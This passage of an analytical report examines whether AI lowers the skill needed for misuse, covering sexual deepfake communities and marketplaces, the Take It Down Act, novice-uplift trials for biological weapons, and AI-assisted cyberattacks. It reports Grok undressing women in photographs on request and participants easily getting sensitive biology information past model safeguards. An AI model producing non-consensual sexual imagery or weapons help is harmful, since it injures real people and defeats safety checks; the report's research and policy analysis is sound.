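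The 56.3% doesn't show that teaching caused anyone to start. The study gives no equivalent figure for the 219 named users who never posted AI-made content. If about 123 of them had also exchanged comments with a teacher, the share would be the same in both groups, and there would be no link between teaching and posting. Even a real difference could have another cause, because someone who has already decided to make sexual deepfakes is more likely to ask how. Frequent commenters also have more chances to meet a teacher and to post an image.

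The study could also observe only when a person first posted an image under their chosen name, not when they first made one. With 71 people, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. People who choose a name on an anonymous site may be unusually committed to it.

Other gaps in the data could make teaching look less important than it is. Users link the same written guides at the start of each new discussion, so some of the other 31 may have learned from a guide without speaking to anyone. A fairer test would compare people who got answers to their questions with people who didn't. About 45% of the comments asking for tools or guides got no response, so there may be enough cases for this comparison.

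Two studies found that most requests for a finished image went unfilled, which gives people a reason to learn to make their own. Medeiros and colleagues found that 62 of 17,702 requests (0.4%) got a reply containing an image or a tool. That figure is probably too low, because their program missed many actions and a maker can post a result without replying to the request. Cui and colleagues matched faces and found fakes for 22.6% of the requests on the forum they studied. A small group of prolific makers supplied many of those fakes.

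### Paying for skill

Some people pay others to make the videos instead. Buyers on MrDeepFakes commissioned them from sellers Han and colleagues call "technically savvy", and related markets now exist on mainstream sites.

*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* examined a model-sharing site where users offer a reward for a file or picture and others compete to supply it. Of the 4,847 requests it studied from October 2023 to January 2025, about 62% asked for an adapter and 30% for images. Requesters paid a reward on 84% of all requests, so skilled help was usually available. The average reward was $6.00 for sexual requests and $5.30 for the rest, though some requesters also paid privately.

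Prices this low suggest that making an adapter isn't a rare skill. A buyer may also pay to save an evening's work, especially as one adapter can produce any number of pictures. Of the 323 requests for real people, 289 were for women. Few requests were openly sexual, but the researchers could not see how people used the finished adapters.

The freelance site in *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* looks similar. About a fifth of its 593 listings for AI-made sexual content offered to train a custom model. The median price for a basic package was between $10 and $25, and the highest was $600, for work such as custom training and a continuing supply of images. Three quarters of the sellers had joined the site in 2025, and several had previously sold something unrelated. Newcomers can apparently learn the work quickly, at least well enough to advertise it, though fewer than half of the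 listings had made a sale.

The freelance listings are better evidence of skill than of abuse. More than half mentioned OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content, and some offered to create a fictional "influencer" to earn money there. Although most listings offered features that could produce deepfakes, only 1.4% explicitly mentioned customers' own reference photographs.

### Why people still need help

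One explanation for the teaching and the trade is that tacit knowledge still matters. Written guides were easy to find on 4chan, but people kept asking questions, and teachers helped them fix problems as well as sending links. If this explanation is right, people still need skill to use the new tools, though the skills are different.

Another explanation, which fits the evidence better, is that skill now matters mainly to people who want better results or prefer to avoid commercial nudify services. About two thirds of the requests for resources on 4chan concerned adapters, models or file-sharing services, and someone who asks for a missing file may already know how to use it. The 4chan users also liked adapters more than commercial nudify products, which are easier to use. About 30% of their reactions to links for those products were negative, whereas almost 90% of their reactions to adapters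 were positive.

Two thirds of the 3,683 Reddit posts and comments that mentioned a nudify service included a referral link, which can earn the poster free credits when someone else signs up or pays. Newcomers need little more than the address to use these services.

In March 2026, ISD found 181 websites that let users make sexual images or videos from photographs of real people. The sites attracted about 40 million visitors a month. Some people visit several sites, and not every visit produces an image, so this figure doesn't measure how many people made them. But probably only a small share of those visitors had any training beforehand.

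Some requests have little to do with skill, because the requester wants an audience as well as a picture, and a nudify website provides only the picture. Some requesters wanted to humiliate a woman in public, and one asked for images of a teacher in the hope of damaging her career. Makers can want an audience too. ISD found that 4chan users call them "wizards", and some makers said they did it for approval.

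### After the largest site closed

Restrictions on tools and websites might still limit misuse, even if making a simple image no longer takes much skill. The main American law on sexual deepfakes, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person online without consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also requires websites that host users' posts to have a process by 19 May 2026 for removing such images when a victim asks.

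Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three other sites after the House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025 and MrDeepFakes closed a week later. The two events came too close together to separate their effects, so they treated them as one. They could not simply compare posting before and after, because a site can grow or shrink for other reasons.

They used the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without the change. For each section where people shared or requested sexual deepfakes, they took other pornographic sections of the same site and gave each a weight. They chose weights that made the weighted average follow the deepfake section's weekly counts as closely as possible before the change. The same weights then gave an estimate for each week afterwards:

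estimate for week *t* = *w*₁*y*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*y*₂(*t*) + …

Here *y*₁(*t*) is the number of posts in the first comparison section that week and *w*₁ is its weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. If the estimate for a week were 1,000 posts and the deepfake section had 1,700, the estimated effect of the change would be the extra 700 posts.

A gap could also arise by chance, so the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if the change had affected that section instead. They then ranked all the sections by how sharply each had departed from its estimate. The evidence against chance is strongest when the deepfake section ranks first among many.

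| Section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly gap from the estimate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
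| Site B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

Five of the seven measures rose clearly, and the other two showed no clear change. The 4chan result looks the largest but has the weakest statistical support, because with only ten sections, each had a one in ten chance of coming first.

These results are good evidence that activity did not collapse, but they don't show that the law had no effect. The method can't separate the effects of the two events from those of anything else that affected only the deepfake sections. The open-weight video models released in 2025, for example, would have increased posting there much more than in sections for ordinary pornography. The law could have discouraged some people while better tools attracted a larger number.

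The timing also raises doubts. On Site A, posting began to diverge from the estimate in mid-March, around a British deadline for websites to assess illegal content and well before the House vote. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, so the comparison there started just as the site was recovering.

The sections also differ in content. "AI-generated" pictures on Site B can show invented people. The site's "fakes" section is closer to sexual deepfakes, and it stayed near its estimate. But users choose the labels, so some may have started to avoid the word "fake".

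The rise on 4chan was mostly in requests for deepfakes. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the whole study period, 86% asked for a sexual deepfake. Requests might even have risen because the closure of MrDeepFakes made fakes harder to get, so people who had relied on the site had to ask elsewhere. That can explain only part of the rise, because MrDeepFakes allowed only celebrity targets and most of the 4chan requests seemed to concern private people.

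The study ended in September 2025, months before websites had to remove anything under the Act, so it tested the effect of a new law and a site closure, not of sustained enforcement. Medeiros and colleagues note that the Act covers people who publish the images and sites that host them, but not people who teach others, request images, or advertise or build the tools. The 4chan users knew this. One told the others that nobody had gone to jail, and another kept "more extreme" images for private encrypted groups, which some users thought the law did not cover. For at least some of them, the Act seems to have changed where they shared images more than whether they made them.

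According to ISD, it has been an offence under British law since February 2026 to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to, and an Act passed that April also criminalised supplying nudify tools. It is too early to know whether these laws have reduced the abuse.

### Cutting off models, apps and websites

Private companies have also restricted access. In August 2024 the model-sharing site banned paid requests for depictions of real people, but *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* found that such requests continued. The ban still allowed people to upload adapters, and uploads of models of real people jumped that month. In May 2025 the site banned all likenesses of real people, which closed the main public source of the almost 35,000 models that *Deepfakes on Demand* had counted.

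Medeiros and colleagues report that mentions of tools and files on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, and suggest that the ban had pushed sharing there. But their records begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't show how common such mentions were before it.

Individual comments show that the ban caused some inconvenience. One user, who could not find adapters for two celebrities, wrote that people now had to make new ones in private. The guides linked from the 4chan discussion led to 156 adapters of 141 famous women, a small fraction of what the model-sharing site had offered. But another website had archived many of the model-sharing site's models, and anyone who had already downloaded one could keep using it.

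The ban mainly protects people well known enough that a stranger has made an adapter of them. *Deepfakes on Demand* found models of Instagram users without many followers, but most private people never had one made of them. Someone who wants a sexual image of a classmate can still use a nudify service.

Those services depend on other companies to reach their users. In March 2026, ISD searched Apple's and Google's app stores with common terms for nudify tools and found many apps. The same searches in June found none. The stores had evidently removed apps that openly advertised the function, but such searches would miss the ordinary photo editors, face-swap apps and clothing try-on apps that ISD notes people can also misuse.

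The websites were still easy to find. Google, Bing and Yahoo all linked to nudify tools on the first page of results, though six leading chatbots refused to list any. ISD also found that about three quarters of the 181 sites relied on one of two mainstream companies to deliver or host their pages, though it did not suggest that either company knew what the sites did. By refusing to serve these sites, the two companies could disrupt most of the market, at least for a while, but many operators run several sites and could quickly move to another provider.

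### Grok in January 2026

Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X, is the clearest case of a company determining how hard misuse is. In late 2025 and early January 2026, a user could reply to a woman's photograph on X and tell Grok to undress her or put her in a transparent bikini, and Grok would post the edited picture in the same conversation. The user did not have to find a tool, collect photographs, learn a program or share the result.

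Cui and colleagues quote an estimate that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. Even if only one in a hundred counted as a sexual deepfake, Grok would have made about 2,700 deepfakes a day, more than four times the daily number on the forum they studied.

After a public outcry, the company limited image generation to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards against undressing people on 14 January. ISD counted more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 asking Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most appeared between late December and 11 January. The number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, and Grok seemed to have stopped producing the requested images.

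Press coverage peaked at about the same time as the requests, so some users would probably have lost interest even without the new safeguards. But Grok's refusals are direct evidence that the restriction worked on X. The people still asking in March probably couldn't easily run a model at home, since they would otherwise have had little reason to keep asking a chatbot that refuses. Nobody knows how many of those who stopped asking went to a nudify service instead.

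### Hosted products and open-weight models

A company that runs a model on its own computers can change what the model will do for every user at once, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the old version and remove its safeguards. This difference affects how much skill a user needs to misuse a model and who can cut off that use.

| | General hosted product | Nudify service | Open-weight model at home |
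|---|---|---|---|
| What the user needs | An account, and sometimes a subscription | A photograph and usually some money | A suitable computer, the right files and some practice |
| Who can restrict it | The company that runs it | The operator, or companies that supply hosting, payment and app listings | Nobody, once the user has a copy |
| How users can get round a restriction | Find a phrasing the safeguards miss, or switch tools | Find a replacement site | No need to |

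The freelance listings suggest that restrictions on hosted products affect which tools people use. Midjourney, a hosted image generator that forbids sexual content, appeared in 47% of the site's ordinary AI-art listings but in only 4% of those for sexual content. DALL-E, which is also restricted, appeared in 0.5%. Sellers of sexual content more often named Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, and 31% of their listings named three or more tools, while ordinary AI listings typically named one. Sellers don't always name their tools, but the pattern suggests that restrictions lead them to use methods that are harder to learn.

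The same may be true of 4chan's teachers. If every major chatbot undressed people on request, far fewer users would need a guide to running a model at home. Even on 4chan, where most people preferred their own equipment, Grok accounted for 13% of mentions of AI models in the second half of 2025, slightly more than Stable Diffusion. Some of the skill makers still need is therefore a result of restrictions on hosted products, and that need could disappear if a large company relaxed its rules.

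*Video Deepfake Abuse* argues that companies' choices predictably affect how people misuse video generators. Its evidence includes search results and tags from Reddit forums and the model-sharing site, which show how often people link each generator with sexual content. The paper has to assume that a generator popular for sexual videos is also popular for sexual deepfakes. Its analysis also leaves out videos that people make by adding other software to an image model, which are a substantial share of AI videos online. Restrictions on hosted products would be least likely to prevent videos of this kind.

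xAI was able to tighten Grok within days of the outcry. A developer that releases an open-weight model has to make most of its decisions beforehand, such as whether to train the model on sexual images. After the release, other people can add what the developer left out, as the trade in adapters shows, but somebody has to have the skill to do it first.

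## What the case says about AI and biological weapons

The forecasters of 2018 expected AI to give unskilled people an expert's abilities. Some people now similarly predict that someone without laboratory training could use an AI model to make a dangerous pathogen (a virus or other microbe that causes disease). Sexual deepfakes make this sound plausible, because teenagers can now make them from one photograph, when it once took thousands of pictures and months of practice. Whether the same could happen in biology depends partly on what has stopped untrained people from making pathogens so far, and specialists disagree about that.

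### Why know-how might stop a beginner

Since the 1980s, commentators have predicted that one new technique after another would let amateurs make biological weapons. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University scholar of weapons programmes, argues that they misjudged the obstacle each time. She thinks the main difficulties have been tacit knowledge and organisation, not access to technology.

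In her main example, a Soviet institute in Russia designed a weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which took five years to produce it. The factory's staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took three years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

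Advice from an AI model is also a set of instructions, so in her view it has the same limits. A beginner cannot tell when the advice is wrong, and even correct advice needs adjusting to the water, equipment and materials at hand. Some knowledge belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. Secrecy makes learning harder. Turning a microbe into a weapon also requires producing it in quantity, keeping it stable and finding a way to spread it, and contamination can ruin the work at any stage.

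Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of weapons programmes, made a similar argument before chatbots existed. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera applies it to AI, arguing that people learn laboratory skills from a mentor at the bench, not from reading.

The Soviet history is strong evidence that documents alone don't transfer a weapons programme, but it is weaker evidence about chatbots. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions and comment on a photograph of a failed experiment, so it has something in common with both the visiting scientists and the documents they had sent. The factory was also meant to produce a weapon on an industrial scale, which is a different task from making a small amount of something contagious.

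### Why it might not

In October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the phrase "tacit knowledge" lumps easy skills together with hard ones. They sort the skills by how long each takes to learn. Handling small volumes of liquid and keeping work sterile take days to learn with a supervisor and weeks without one. Following a long procedure correctly and recognising common faults take weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure or diagnose an undocumented failure can take years.

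They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but think the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. As evidence that these skills are common, they cite an estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022, and a yearly competition in which 7,500 students, some still at school, engineer living organisms.

Most of those students had teachers and a working laboratory, so their numbers are weak evidence of what someone could learn alone. The figures also complicate the prediction about AI, because if so many people already have the basic skills, lack of skill can't be the main reason that biological attacks are rare. An AI model that taught only those skills would add to an already large number of people who have them.

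*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper by Brent and McKelvey (2025), goes further and concludes that models can already guide "motivated users" to develop a biological weapon. It argues that safety assessments are wrong to assume that this requires tacit knowledge. One of its examples is the Norwegian terrorist who made explosives in 2011 without formal training. But explosives, unlike pathogens, don't have to be kept alive. The paper's evidence about AI is text the models wrote, and nobody tested whether a beginner could follow it in a laboratory.

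Both sides agree that beginners can learn simple techniques and that expert judgement takes years to develop. They disagree about how much judgement a dangerous pathogen requires, and nobody can ethically run the experiment that would settle this. Researchers therefore test people on written plans, examination questions or harmless organisms. Governments may know more than they publish. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks was confidential.

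### Tests on paper

In the first trials, participants planned an attack and researchers compared the plans. RAND (2024) gave some teams a chatbot and the internet and others only the internet, and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. It concluded that the chatbot's worrying answers mostly repeated information that was easy to find online. OpenAI tested GPT-4 that year with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, gains small enough to be due to chance.

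*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, found that language models added no meaningful risk beyond that of the internet. It also noted that making a biological weapon takes more than information, including physical work. Its finding about information was reasonable for the models of the time, but those models were much weaker than today's.

By May 2025, Anthropic felt it could no longer rely on such findings. It released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models, partly because of a trial in which beginners wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Such trials typically had only eight to ten participants, and a higher score did not mean a workable plan. In the company's trial of the previous model, even the best plan contained mistakes that would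 have made it fail.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of work that people can do entirely on a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, sometimes with AI models and sometimes without. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer design and coding tasks, either with the models or without them. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

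Novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, roughly 3.4 times as high. The paper's headline figure of "4.16×" is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them. This supports part of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, since a user who can't judge an answer may reject a good one or ask the wrong question. But the remedy could be simple, because a novice who copied the model's answers would have scored higher. Safeguards did little to stop the participants, almost 90% of whom reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

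### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best test of hands-on laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

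Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy. The organisers stated the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

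Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but with only nine successes its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result therefore fits anything from a large drop in success to a more than twofold increase. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

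Other measures slightly favoured AI. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

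In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of beginners succeeded with AI and 55.3% with only the internet. The second figure counts against the view that beginners need a mentor, because keeping cells free of contamination and judging their health by eye are standard examples of tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that video can convey some of what written instructions leave out.

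The trial could overstate or understate what a real attacker could do with AI. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and free materials, and they did not have to hide their work or combine the separate tasks into one project. A real attacker would face harder conditions. But participants could not study outside the sessions, and 40% of those with AI never showed the models a picture of their work. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation that helped run the trial, noted that companies released four new frontier models while it was under way.

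Forecasters had expected a much larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the success rates before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
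| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions. The virologists did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though there were only 17 of them.

### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and cast doubt on many people's reading of the trial as proof that hands-on skill was the obstacle. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, concentrated on the DNA task. Before starting any lab work, participants had to work out which pieces to join and how, which they could do on a computer.

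| Stage of the DNA task | People with AI |
|---|---|
| Took part in the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people as choosing correctly, because it gave credit to those who requested the right pieces along with wrong ones. By that count, only 21% of the people with a sound plan succeeded at the bench. The new count leaves 29 people with a sound plan, of whom 41% succeeded. The other 31 had plans that could not have worked, however skilled they were at the bench.

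If those 31 had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, wrong advice clearly caused some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes.

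Their analysis partly supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who warned that beginners would not notice errors in AI advice. But it weakens her conclusion, because a better model can fix that problem without the user learning anything. Laboratory practice would still matter, and nobody yet knows how much a current model would raise the success rate. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

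### What companies assumed by autumn 2026

For the newest models, the public evidence comes mostly from system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with a model. In these reports, companies increasingly assume that a model could help beginners. In July 2025, OpenAI put its ChatGPT agent in the "High" category for biology and switched on the matching safeguards, while admitting that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice. It rated GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as High, one level below Critical.

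Anthropic has separate categories for known and new weapons. In June 2026, it treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons but judged the model to be below the threshold for new ones. The company called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic kept the known-weapons assumption for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. According to an outside review by MCNAIR, the known-weapons category covers significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds". Such people aren't necessarily complete beginners. Companies also use the category to choose safeguards, so placing a model in it is a decision about how cautious to be and doesn't measure how many people would succeed. MCNAIR urged Anthropic to run more tests with human participants and commission independent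 assessments.

Tests of the models alone are becoming less useful for this purpose. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the questions no longer distinguish one model from another. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risk. These gains are a reason to doubt that the 2025 trial still describes what AI can do for a beginner, but they don't show what a new trial would find.

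### Five features of synthetic media

The skill barrier to making deepfakes fell with the help of five features of the technology:

1. The work is wholly digital. Software turns a photograph or recording into the finished fake.
2. The maker sees at once whether it worked.
3. Failure is cheap. Another attempt takes minutes and costs little or nothing.
4. Expertise can be packed into a product, such as a nudify service.
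5. Rough results still do harm, at least when the fake is sexual.

Biology is only partly digital. AI made a large difference to the computer tasks in the study by Zhang and colleagues but no clear difference to whether people finished the laboratory work in the other study, though the two studies used different people and tasks. The digital part may grow. An article from the University of Cambridge suggests that AI could erode the barrier of tacit knowledge as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. A person who could send a design to an automated laboratory would not need laboratory skills, but the laboratory's owner could refuse the order, much as the company behind a hosted image generator can refuse a request.

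Feedback is also slower and harder to interpret in laboratory work than in face swapping. Anyone can see that a swapped face is blurred, but OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes laboratory work as involving failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Participants in the Active Site trial could have DNA from their experiments checked within 24 hours, which is quick for a laboratory but far slower than looking at a picture. They were also working towards a known, harmless result, whereas someone making a pathogen would have no safe way to find out whether it could cause an outbreak.

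Participants in the trial had unlimited attempts and paid for nothing, but 144 of the 153 did not complete the core tasks. Someone working alone would have to buy equipment, wait days for each result and risk infection. Each purchase would give a supplier another chance to notice something suspicious. Fear of discovery alone can set a programme back. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites cases in which the prospect of an inspection or police activity led weapons makers to stop work, move equipment or destroy material.

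Biology most resembles synthetic media in that some of the expertise it requires is built into products. Researchers already buy ready-made DNA, kits for common procedures and outside testing, and the trial's participants used such products too. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents could take the first steps in operating specialised biological software, which may spare users some of the expertise it requires. But each of these products covers only one step, and no service supplies a finished pathogen the way a nudify service supplies a finished image.

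The customer also has to fit the steps together in a particular laboratory, and models still do this poorly. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tested nine models on 149 changes that scientists had made to published procedures during real experiments. A model had to make each change and follow its effects through the later steps. The best scored 59.2% and the others between 34.1% and 47.1%. These scores are low enough to support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that instructions that work in one place often fail in another, although the Soviet factory had no assistant that could get even half of the adjustments right.

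The largest difference is that a clumsy sexual deepfake still humiliates the person it shows, while a dead or contaminated culture harms nobody except perhaps its maker. Jia and colleagues say that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error, which would help a beginner finish, but the end product still has to work. Biological weapons therefore have no equivalent to the early years of deepfakes, when makers could do serious harm with poor tools.

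The ease of making deepfakes is therefore weak evidence that untrained people will soon be able to make pathogens. But biology is becoming more like synthetic media as more of its work moves onto computers and into products.

### Many small harms and one large one

The comparison can also make biology look safer than it is. Each deepfake harms one person or a few, so most of the expected harm comes from the very large number of attempts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a contagious pathogen reproduces by itself and can spread around the world. A single successful attack could therefore kill more people than anyone could harm in a lifetime of making deepfakes.

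A high failure rate is then much less reassuring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups try to cause an outbreak over a decade and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.2%. If AI made each group 2.6 times as likely to succeed, which is the top of the plausible range for a typical task in the trial, that chance would rise to about 0.5%. Nearly every group would still fail, and a trial with 153 people could never detect the change. But if a successful attempt killed a million people, expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to about 5,200.

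Parry and colleagues asked forecasters a similar question about the real world. Before the trial's results were out, the forecasters' median estimate was a 0.3% chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Parry and colleagues then asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it. The median estimate rose to 0.7%. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, the increase of 0.4 percentage points would add 400 expected deaths in 2028.

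These estimates are rough. The middle half of the forecasters' first answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, and the question included laboratory accidents. The same people had overestimated what AI would do in the trial, and their median fell to 0.2% once they knew the result. Still, the forecasters thought a fivefold uplift for beginners would only roughly double the danger, presumably because other obstacles would remain and many of the risks don't involve beginners.

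The difference in scale also changes whose abilities matter. Sexual deepfakes became a mass problem when untrained people could make them, because each new user could add victims. With pathogens, modest help to a few trained people could be more dangerous than extensive help to thousands of beginners who still fail. In the 2026 trials for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on written tasks with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

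Accounts of actual use also suggest that AI helps trained scientists. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, all of which the company blocked, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Richard Moulange described viruses that trained researchers designed with AI, which infect only bacteria and worked better than the best natural ones. Five cases that one company chose to publish are a small and selective sample, and scientists have legitimate reasons to study dangerous microbes. But a trial that recruits only beginners can't measure how much AI helps trained scientists, and METR expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run.

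With deepfakes, governments and companies could also count images, hear from victims and tighten the rules afterwards, as xAI did with Grok. They can learn much less from the absence of a large biological attack, because it could mean that the skill barrier is holding or that hardly anyone has tried. METR therefore argues that companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they need them.

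Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to building policy on worst cases. She blames exaggerated fears for costly and ineffective biosecurity projects after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and warns that new restrictions could hold back useful medicine. She would rather watch what scientists can do with AI and put more effort into export controls and inspections. Her objection is stronger for models that a company runs itself than for open-weight models, because the company can add restrictions if a later trial finds a large effect, but nobody can recall copies of open weights.

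## What the case says about AI and cyberattacks

Cyberattacks have more in common with deepfakes than biological weapons do. Cyberattacks share four of the five features that helped make deepfakes easy: the work is entirely digital, an intruder usually learns quickly whether a break-in has worked, the intruder can easily try again, and programmers can build their expertise into tools for other people. The fifth feature, that crude results can still do harm, applies in part, because an intruder who bungles a blackmail attempt may already have exposed thousands of people's records.

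### Defenders, targets and money

Hacking differs from deepfakes partly because defenders can take away what a tool depends on. When a software maker issues a patch to fix a flaw, any attack tool that relied on the flaw stops working against customers who install the patch. The subject of a sexual deepfake can't do anything similar about a photograph that is already online.

AI also speeds up the repair of software flaws. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. However, these updates protect only the organisations that install them.

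The targets of cyberattacks also vary more. A nudify service treats one photograph much like another, but company networks differ in software, layout and monitoring, so an attack that works on one may fail on another. Attackers also get less complete feedback, because they may not know when defenders have noticed them.

To make money from breaking into a network, a criminal has to work out what is valuable, get the victim to pay or find a buyer, and launder the money, as fraudsters who used voice clones also had to. Someone who only wants to leak a company's files or stop its work can skip most of this. Easier hacking tools should therefore increase leaks and disruption sooner than extortion, just as easier deepfake tools increased sexual abuse more than fraud.

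### Attack kits before AI

Long before chatbots existed, unskilled people could attack computers by running programs that someone else wrote. Security researchers call these people "script kiddies". Some of the programs were free, and criminals sold or rented out others as ready-made kits.

The same trade developed around ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. In ransomware as a service, a developer supplies the software and often the means of collecting payment, and takes a fee or a share of the ransom. The customer chooses the victims and either breaks in or buys access from someone who already has. Gibson and colleagues compared nudify sites to malware-as-a-service, which is the older business.

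A beginner who could already rent a working attack kit gains less from a chatbot than one who had nothing.

But a kit does only what its author prepared it to do. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) states that before AI, unskilled attackers could not exploit even known flaws without code from more skilled programmers. When a kit failed on an unfamiliar system, its user could not repair it. An AI model can write new code for the system at hand and respond when that code fails, so it replaces some of the tacit knowledge that a kit leaves out. A beginner also no longer has to find and trust a criminal supplier.

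In an assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC judged it highly likely that the spread of AI tools would enable more states and other groups to break into systems. The forecast has a date, unlike many of the early deepfake warnings, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many of the new attackers would be unskilled.

### Three ways AI can produce more attacks

AI can increase the number of attacks in three ways, which people often confuse in public discussion. It may enable people who could not attack before, or let existing attackers attack more often or target more victims. AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions with little supervision, may also conduct attacks themselves, making human skill and working hours matter much less. A rise in attacks is evidence of a lower skill barrier only if some of the additional attacks come from people who previously lacked the skill.

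Suppose 100 skilled attackers make ten attempts each in a year, for a total of 1,000. That total would double if 1,000 newcomers made one attempt each, or if the original 100 made 20 each. The count would be the same in both cases, but the police would be looking for 1,100 people in the first and 100 in the second. AI agents could produce either result, since a newcomer can give an agent a target and an expert can run many agents at once.

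### Beginners with and without AI

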